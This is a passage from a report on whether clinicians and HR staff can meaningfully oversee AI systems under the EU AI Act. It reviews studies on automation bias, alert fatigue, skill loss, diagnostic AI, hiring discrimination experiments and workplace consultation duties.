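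*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Sterz and colleagues recommend going further and exposing overseers to real system errors in training. But a warning can also make people reject too many correct outputs. Suppose it raised an overseer's catch rate from 60% to 80% and her false override rate from 5% to 10%. With a system that errs in 2% of cases, the total would rise from 57 to 102 errors per 1,000 cases. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that the Act encourages such overcorrection, because automation bias is the only bias it names.

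Enforcement will be difficult. One bad decision isn't enough to prove that the overseer was biased, and people may disagree about what the right hiring decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine time stamps to see how quickly the overseer made decisions. For example, a recruiter who accepted 200 rankings in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each.

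The employer must also consider Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still breach Article 22. If a recruiter follows the ranking nearly every time, their review may not count as human involvement.

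### Four ways to organise the review

**Review of every case** can stop any error. It suits systems that are often wrong, or cases in which one missed error does great harm. For accurate systems, this design is the most likely to add errors, as the table of 1,000 cases shows.

**Samples** take far less time to review. A reviewer checks a random selection of outputs, usually after they have taken effect, which is too late to protect the people in those cases. A large enough sample can show the error rate and whether that rate is changing. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no errors. With a sample of 150, the chance falls to 5%, but a reviewer who recognises only 60% of errors would still find none 16% of the time.

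**Alerts** send selected cases to the overseer. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) defines the aim for AI agents as requesting help as rarely as possible while keeping failures to request needed help below a set limit. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds with it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set.

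Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a pair whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. An in-house team that compares two versions of its model should therefore measure how much review each one needs as well as its accuracy.

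Alerts based on a model's own confidence can miss errors it makes with high confidence. The EDPS warns that a system may register great uncertainty and carry on regardless unless its developers built in a way to hand over to a person. The problem is worse if the system registers no uncertainty. The invented sepsis model treated missing blood results as normal, so it might have assigned high confidence to its low score. The hospital should base some alerts on simple facts about the input, such as a missing result, as well as the model's confidence.

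A second reader can judge the case before seeing the AI's output. This reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first partly counters anchoring but also makes them like the system less.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) shows why an independent reader is attractive. If a person detects 80% of hazards, a fairly weak AI detects 60%, and their errors are independent, both miss 20% × 40% = 8% of hazards, so together they detect 92%. But a nurse and an alert that both rely on the same late blood test will tend to miss the same patients, and in the worst case the AI adds nothing to the nurse's 80%. Two readers also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and their errors are independent, 19% of those patients will get at least one flag.

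The evidence on the order of judgement is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other. This doesn't settle whether the clinician should judge first, but it is a reason to show her the output before she makes the final decision. She can record her own view, then see the score and explain any change.

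### A time budget

Each of these designs takes staff time. Suppose the employer receives 600 applications for a group of vacancies and a proper check takes four minutes. One recruiter would need 40 hours, a full working week, to check them all. If managers allow her three eight-hour days, she has 2.4 minutes for each application and will have to skim. Rieger and Manzey (2020) note that earlier research suggests people rely more on a decision aid under time pressure.

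| Design | Applications checked | Time at four minutes each | Can it stop a particular error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | 600 | 40 hours | Yes |
| Random sample after the decision | 150 | 10 hours | No |
| Alerts on 20% of cases | 120 | 8 hours | Only in the cases it selects |
| Second reader who judges first | 600 | 40 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | Yes |

Within the three days, the recruiter could check the 120 applications that trigger an alert, a random 90 of the others, and a further 60 that she reads before seeing their rank. These 270 applications would take 18 hours, leaving six for settling disagreements, recording her decisions and taking breaks. If she checks them all before sending any rejections, she can still correct the errors she finds.

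The budget should also cover the time it takes to disagree. If accepting a ranking takes one click and overriding it takes a ten-minute form, 30 overrides take five hours, which gives the recruiter a good reason to override less often. Sterz and colleagues warn of this effect when overseers must file a report after each override. The employer could shorten the form and also ask her to justify a few randomly chosen acceptances.

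In the hospital, a five-minute review every hour takes two hours a day, every day of the year. If the rota has no room for it, the hospital should rewrite the task or hire someone before switching on the alert.

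## Whether clinicians can oversee clinical AI

Researchers often test whether clinicians can oversee AI by deliberately showing them wrong output. In most of these experiments, clinicians accepted much of it, even when they had years of experience. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the clinician has to check and how easy that is.

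### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

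| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Errors overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 29% |

A radiologist who accepted all 40 suggestions without looking at the images would have been wrong 30% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists had a lower error rate, and theirs was only slightly better.

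These figures probably exaggerate the problem in a clinic. The suggestions in the experiment were wrong 12 times in 40, much more often than real screening software is, and no patient depended on the radiologists' answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the same images without one.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a later experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% on the same cases without AI. The readers could find many of these cancers themselves, but they found fewer when they expected the AI to mark them. The emergency nurse runs the same risk with the sepsis alert,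 since it is easy to treat a low score as a reason not to look for sepsis.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested the opposite error. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI had marked something harmless, the least experienced readers rated 63% as normal without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the result suggests that experience helps most when readers can look directly at what the AI has marked.

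*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. We can't tell from this figure whether the AI made the clinicians worse at diagnosis, because their total number of errors may have fallen.

Some of this bias may be ordinary trust in a competent adviser. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

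### Warnings, explanations and training

Warning people that an AI system can be wrong has made them less likely to adopt its errors in some studies, but the evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians who read chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

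Another remedy is to have the system explain its output. In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with the highlighting. That difference of about two points could easily be due to chance, so the explanations did little to help clinicians notice a biased model.

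Research since then hasn't made explanations look much more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Sánchez points out that many such explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction, so they may not match how the model reached it. Even an accurate highlight only shows the radiologist where to look, and she still has to decide whether the spot is a tumour.

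General training about AI may not be enough either. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with a language model. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Physicians were therefore still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training, although the trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. This is a reason for concern at any hospital that plans to meet its oversight duty with a short online course.

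An overseer's stated confidence doesn't show whether they have checked the AI's output properly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded why trainee radiologists changed their answers after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

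### Loss of skill after routine use

Clinicians who usually work with AI may get worse at working without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews in detail. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

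The study has serious weaknesses. The researchers did not assign centres at random or compare them with similar centres that had no AI. Differences between the patients in the two periods, the season or other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Three months is too short to show whether a loss lasts, and the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a prompt.

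In a randomised trial of 685 patients, such software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. So patients may gain from the AI while it runs and lose something when it is off. That could be a good trade-off for most patients, but it is a worse one for oversight, because an overseer needs unaided skill to find what the system has missed. A hospital can schedule some sessions without AI and track each doctor's detection rate over the years, which would also produce better evidence than two three-month periods.

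### Why the Swedish screening trial went well

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists worked with AI. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from calling back far more healthy women.

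The trial also counted cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which an earlier reading might have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is good evidence that AI-supported reading was no worse, but not that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three ways to use AI in screening: replacing one of the two readers, sorting examinations by risk, or supporting a radiologist during the reading. The MASAI trial combined the last two. According to its first report (Lång and colleagues, 2023), the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's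 marks on suspicious spots.

Several features of this workflow may have helped:

- A mark on an image is quick to check. The radiologist looks at the spot and judges it with skills she already has. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the idea.
- The second radiologist's time went to the examinations most likely to contain a cancer. This has a possible drawback, because radiologists who see many cancers in a row may shift their threshold without noticing.
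- Checking the AI didn't come on top of a full day's work, because the AI had removed many second readings.
- The radiologists used real, tested software, so they met far fewer wrong prompts than the radiologists in the 2023 experiment.

MASAI tested these features together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also measured the combined performance of radiologists and software. The AI group could have done well even if the radiologists rarely corrected the software, so the trial is better evidence for this way of organising screening than for the radiologists' ability to catch AI errors.

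### When the system diagnoses better than the doctor

A complete diagnosis from an AI system is harder for a physician to check than a mark on a scan, which a radiologist can check by looking at it. The difficulty grows when the system is better at diagnosis than the physician.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented results for MAI-DxO, a program in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the program scored 80% and physicians 47%.

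*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the simulation. The physician or program receives two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model with the full case file answers. If the original case didn't include a test, this model makes up a plausible result.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that in the first version, 21 physicians had to work without the textbooks and colleagues they would normally consult. The 2026 comparison partly answers this objection, since references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them far behind the program. But it compared the program with individual physicians, whereas a hospital would normally involve specialists in such hard cases. The journal's cases also included no healthy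 patients, so they can't show how often the program would diagnose disease in healthy people.

A study in *Science* in spring 2026 had a similar result to Microsoft's. It found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

With a gap this wide, a physician who trusts her own diagnosis over the program's will usually be wrong. Suppose she sees 100 emergency patients like those in Microsoft's simulation, and her mistakes are independent of the program's. If she insisted on her own diagnosis every time, she would correct about nine of the program's errors and introduce about 42 new ones. If the same patients tend to be difficult for both to diagnose, she would correct fewer than nine.

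She could change her mind after seeing the program's answer, but physicians in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues gained little from a model's advice. Fifty physicians worked on written cases, and their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit. Poor prompts may be part of the reason. Checking a diagnosis also takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a physician who couldn't find the answer may not recognise it either.

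A physician who disagrees with the AI's diagnosis can still order another test or ask a specialist, which takes time and money but avoids discarding a correct diagnosis. Another test is most useful when it can tell the two diagnoses apart and the patient can safely wait for the result.

### Facts that the system lacks

The discussion so far has assumed that the overseer must catch a wrong diagnosis using the same information as the system. A clinician can also correct the system when she has information about the patient that it lacks, even if it reasons better than she does.

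The hypothetical 70-year-old man with sepsis arrived confused. His daughter could have told the nurse that he is normally sharp, which makes confusion a much stronger warning sign. The sepsis model uses only vital signs and blood results, so it could not take this into account. The same would be true if he took a medicine that keeps his pulse low, if his blood sample came from the wrong patient, or if he did not want intensive care.

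Microsoft's simulation can't show how good clinicians are at this. The answering model had the whole case file, so every relevant fact was available to anyone who asked the right question. The physicians also never saw a patient. The real emergency cases in the *Science* study had a similar limit. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the AI worked from text alone, while clinicians also respond to images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

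Outside medicine, the call workers who screened reports of child maltreatment apparently did this when they noticed wrong risk scores. One can reasonably expect the same of a nurse who has just spoken to the patient, but the clinical trials described here did not measure it.

The clinician's advantage may also shrink. In one of Nori and colleagues' cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model identified an antibiotic as the likely cause and ordered expensive scans. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it. A real patient might have denied it to a computer, or found a computer easier to tell than a clinician. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the program and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.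 The study should give a better idea of what patients will tell a computer.

A nurse might also count the same fact twice, for example by moving a patient up the queue because of a fast pulse that the score already includes. The screen should therefore list the data behind each score and the time of each measurement, so that she can see what is missing or out of date. The most useful question to ask her is what she knows that isn't on the list. Where possible, she should enter the missing fact and let the model calculate a new score.

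### Time pressure and alert fatigue

Catching errors takes time. In the first version of Microsoft's simulation, physicians had no time limit and averaged 11.8 minutes per case. An emergency physician will rarely have that long to review a computer's opinion. The experiments with wrong suggestions also took place away from crowded waiting rooms, so clinicians on a busy shift may catch even fewer errors.

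Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to alerts because so many have been false. Researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product used in hundreds of US hospitals, on 38,455 hospital stays. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients with sepsis, and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. At that rate, a nurse checks about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis, which takes about 40 minutes if each check takes five. After a week of this, she has good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

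The test measured the model's alerts, not the nurses' reactions, so it can't show how many true alerts they ignored. Reminding staff to take every alert seriously is unlikely to work for long. A hospital that built its own model can raise the alert threshold or remove alerts that never change treatment. A higher threshold will miss more patients, so the physician who accepted the model should approve the change and check whether it requires a new assessment. Staff can plausibly review a handful of patients a day properly, as with Duke's Sepsis Watch.

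The Epic model was in use for a long time before anyone outside the company measured how poorly it performed. Nurses and doctors may have missed the problem without being careless, because a false alert looks much the same whether 20% or 88% of alerts are false. To measure the model's performance, an analyst with access to the records has to count the alerts and the missed cases across the whole hospital.

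### Authority to deviate and fear of liability

Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have authority, but a junior nurse or doctor may formally have it and still not use it. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* is based on interviews with 22 health professionals, 17 of whom worried about AI that gives wrong answers with high confidence. A consultant surgeon said that "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". This is a senior doctor's opinion of his juniors, and hospitals differ a good deal in how freely juniors speak. A hospital can easily check whether its own junior staff ever override the system. If only consultants do, the juniors on the night shift are probably not overseeing it.

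Clinicians may also worry about being sued whichever way they decide. In malpractice cases, courts usually consider whether a doctor departed from customary care, and it is not yet settled whether using AI is customary. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The ethicist Daniel Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. It will take time for such cases to show how courts treat a doctor's decision to override AI.

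Fear of liability could lead some clinicians to follow the system because a recorded override would look bad if the patient died. Others may order unnecessary tests to protect themselves, though Sánchez found no study that had examined this. But Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. A hospital therefore has to hold clinicians responsible for checking properly without punishing every override that turns out badly.

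Recording the reasons helps with both. Sokol advises clinicians to be able to give a reason for following or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it. A note such as "Low score, but newly confused according to his daughter" takes a few seconds to type, and would be far easier to defend a year later than an unexplained click.

EU law gives clinicians little certainty about their own liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and prove that a product was defective, but it doesn't cover negligence by the doctor who used the product. It does count anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that wrote its own alert may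 face claims both as the alert's manufacturer and over its staff's mistakes, with no vendor to share the cost. The hospital should ask its insurer about both kinds of claim before launching the alert, and tell staff in writing how far it will support them when they override the alert in good faith.

### Which tasks clinicians can do

The evidence supports giving clinicians some parts of oversight and keeping others away from them.

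| Task | Can clinicians do it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Check a spot that the system has marked on an image | Yes, especially experienced readers | Few false marks and enough time to look |
| Add facts about the patient that the system lacks | Probably, but clinical trials have hardly measured it | They have seen the patient, and the screen lists the data behind the output |
| Find what the system has missed | Yes, but less well than without AI | They look before they see the output, and regularly practise without AI |
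| Overrule a diagnosis on the same information | Seldom with benefit if the system is more accurate than they are | They use the disagreement to order a test or ask a specialist |
| Notice that the system performs badly overall | Not from single cases | An analyst counts errors and reports them to the ward |

In the invented hospital, the nurse should therefore begin her hourly review with the patients, not their scores. When a patient looks worse than their score suggests, she checks which facts the model lacked, which doesn't require understanding how it works. If the hospital later replaces the alert with a system that proposes full diagnoses, it can't simply ask her or the emergency physicians to approve them. It would need to decide in advance which disagreements lead to another test, who pays for the extra tests, and who bears the longer wait.

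## Whether HR staff can oversee hiring and personnel AI

Recruiters seldom learn what became of the applicants they rejected, whereas a nurse who overrules a sepsis score usually learns within a day or two whether she was right. Even when recruiters hire somebody, it takes months to see how well that person does the job, and the evidence is often just a manager's opinion.

Hiring decisions may also have no right answer for an overseer to learn. Doctors can usually agree afterwards on whether a patient had sepsis, but two good recruiters may prefer different people for the same job. People also disagree about what makes a shortlist fair, and Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the overseer would have to accept the provider's view of fairness. An employer that built its own tool can settle this by writing down a definition of fairness before launch. Otherwise its developers may test for one kind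 of fairness while its recruiters look for another.

### Reasonable rejections that form a pattern

Suppose the employer's ranking tool has handled ten similar vacancies. For each one, 40 women and 60 men applied, and the totals look like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Shortlisted | 60 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 15% | 25% |

The tool gives a reason for every rejection, such as a two-year gap since the last relevant job. The recruiter checks the CVs, sees that the reasons are true and accepts them. But at the men's rate, 100 women would have reached the shortlist, about 40 more than did. The files of the 340 rejected women don't show which 40 these would have been.

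A recruiter who handles only one of these vacancies might see 6 of 40 women and 15 of 60 men shortlisted. With so few applicants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 percentage points in the women's favour to 26 in the men's. After ten vacancies, the range narrows to between 5 and 15 points in the men's favour. If ten recruiters handled one vacancy each, none of them would have enough cases to notice the difference.

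Dividing 15% by 25% gives a selection ratio of 0.6. A common rule of thumb in the United States is that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that this US rule may not suit the EU.

A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either. Suppose the tool shortlists only people with an accounting certificate. If 160 of the women and 400 of the men have one, the tool shortlisted 37.5% of the certificate holders in both groups, so the requirement explains the whole difference. The employer should then ask whether the job needs the certificate, because EU equality law also covers neutral rules that put one sex at a disadvantage without good reason. If instead 240 women and 360 men have the certificate, the rates among holders are 25% and 42%, and the requirement explains none of the difference.

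To make this comparison, the employer has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names, which worked for 94.5% of people in their test, with very few errors. Names are a much poorer guide to ethnic origin and no guide to disability. The GDPR gives special protection to data on both, so an employer needs a specific legal ground to record them, even to look for bias.

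In-house teams may also lack the right software. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined eight packages that help non-experts build models and tested them on HR data. Very few had a dashboard that showed fairness measures for different groups.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of an investment's return to give back to a lender.

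The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. HR staff earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw recommendations from a fair model, and a third saw recommendations from a generic model. The generic model strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, and the researchers told the group that saw it that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

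Participants followed the generic models just as often as the fair ones, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The models still changed who was successful. Participants who decided alone favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it became a preference for men. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair ones did not remove bias by nationality.

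This experiment suggests that recruiters' shortlists can lean towards a ranking tool's recommendations even when the recruiters often disagree with it. An employer might therefore be wrong to take frequent disagreement as proof of their independence.

EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Participants overrode the fair models partly to suit their own preferences, but these preferences affected their choices no more with AI than without it.

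The task was also very different from real recruitment. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and couldn't read a CV or talk to anyone, so they couldn't contribute much that the model lacked. Most of them would have earned more by following either model every time, but the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants, which may exaggerate this advantage.

In later interviews and workshops, thirteen participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. When their view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. An employer that wants recruiters to question unfair rankings should therefore make this an explicit part of their job.

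### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 people in the United States, recruited online rather than through HR departments. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. All five candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student or cultural groups signalled their race.

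The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. For the moderately biased ones, they copied the preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking such CVs. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated chance of choosing two white candidates for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

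| AI recommendations | Chance of choosing two white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

Participants also followed biased advice for low-paid jobs. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor did not fully resist them. For well-paid jobs, they were 45 percentage points less likely to prefer white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no clear difference, though few participants had much.

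Some participants first took a test that measures how quickly people associate racial groups with high or low status. They then chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports bias training.

Because the four suitable candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the AI, and nobody could call any single choice a mistake. This setup probably exaggerates how closely people would follow advice about candidates who differ in quality. But recruiters often face near-ties around the shortlist cut-off, where a small bias in the ranking can decide who gets an interview.

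### Recruiters at work

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters at Jobindex, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, AI recommends up to 100 candidates, and the recruiters can use or skip these recommendations. They then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The search results hide names, photos and gender. The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

The main measure was the selection ratio, which compares a woman's chance of being contacted with a man's. If recruiters had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they skipped the AI's recommendations and 0.85 when they looked at them first. When they looked first, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates they took from the AI's list and 0.88 for those they then found themselves.

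This result is more encouraging for human oversight than either experiment's, but it doesn't show that the AI made recruiters fairer. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly by how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they used them may have differed from the rest. The ratio also compared the people contacted with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for the job. Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired.

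The employer in the running example could still copy one feature of this workflow by having recruiters look for good candidates outside the tool's shortlist. Choosing different recruiters might help less. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance between vacancies, possibly because the recruiters all used the same search software.

Generative AI can influence recruiters before they see any ranking. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people in the United States who had used it in hiring, most of them recruiters. They believed they kept the final say, but AI was helping to define job requirements, write interview criteria and summarise conversations with candidates. A recruiter who reads only a summary can't notice what it left out, so the original CV should be one click away.

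Interviewees also described a loss of skill, especially among junior recruiters. The study can't show how common this is, since only 19 of the 560 people the researchers contacted on LinkedIn took part.

Overriding a hiring tool more often doesn't necessarily lead to better hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, cites a study of 15 service companies by Hoffman and colleagues (2018). Where managers appeared to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations, the people hired did worse on average. The exceptions may not have been the cause, because managers may have made more of them for jobs that were hard to fill. An employer should still compare how long hires stay when recruiters follow the tool and when they override it.

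### Questions an HR officer could answer

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for hiring tools built on another company's language model. They wrote it with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their scenario, a bank builds the tool and its HR department uses it, so the bank would be a combined-role organisation.

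The checklist has 488 questions, 40 of them on human oversight under Article 14. They are meant for developers and compliance staff, but they also show how much an overseer would need to know. The table paraphrases some of the oversight questions and two from the parts on logs and transparency. The answers in the second column are a judgement about a typical HR officer.

| Question | Could an HR officer answer it unaided? |
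|---|---|
| Who is responsible for oversight, and at which stages? | Yes, if the employer has written it down |
| Does more than one person review a case, and what happens if they disagree? | Yes |
| When should someone override the output? | Partly; she knows the job but not where the model tends to fail |
| Does the system decline to give a score when it is very uncertain? | No, she needs the developers |
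| Are the explanations themselves written by a language model, and so possibly unreliable? | No, she needs the developers |
| What happens to applications already processed when the system stops because of a fault? | Partly; she can decide whom to reconsider, but developers must identify the affected cases |
| Is the difference between two candidates' scores statistically meaningful? | No, she needs an analyst |
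| At what threshold does a difference between groups trigger a warning? | No, she needs an analyst, though HR and legal staff should help set it |

The question about scores could change recruiters' work the most. If the tool can't reliably distinguish a candidate who scores 82 from one who scores 79, the screen should show the two as equal.

Sometimes the developers won't know the answer either. Punzi and colleagues explain that the company behind a general-purpose model only has to give fairly high-level information to those who build on it. An employer whose ranking tool relies on a licensed model should ask for the missing details before signing the contract. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the checklist with users.

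### Informing workers under Article 26(7)

Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. The article does not require the employer to ask for their agreement or share test results. The procedure follows existing EU and national rules on informing workers.

The duty clearly covers a tool that ranks employees for promotion. It is less clear whether the duty covers a tool that ranks only outside applicants, who are not yet workers and have their own right to information under Article 26(11). Most tools will eventually rank an internal applicant, so an employer would be wise to inform the representatives anyway.

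Tools that assess existing staff are easier to oversee in one respect, because employees who are turned down still work at the company. They can complain about a missed promotion, and managers can see how well they do afterwards. But a company may promote only 30 people a year, too few for reliable comparisons between groups. Performance ratings could serve as a check on the tool, but they may share its bias if the developers trained it on earlier ratings by the same managers.

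### Works councils as an outside check

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them to their employer. Its members don't answer to the developers, so it can provide some of the outside check that an in-house tool lacks.

How much it can do depends on national law. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils several powers that matter here:

- The employer must inform the council in good time when it plans to use AI in working procedures.
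- The council may bring in an expert to assess the AI, normally at the employer's expense.
- Guidelines for selecting people need the council's consent, even if AI helped to draw them up.
- In companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, the council must consent to each hire, though it can refuse only for reasons listed in the act. The employer has to show it the application documents, including those of rejected applicants.
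- The council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A log of each recruiter's overrides could well count.

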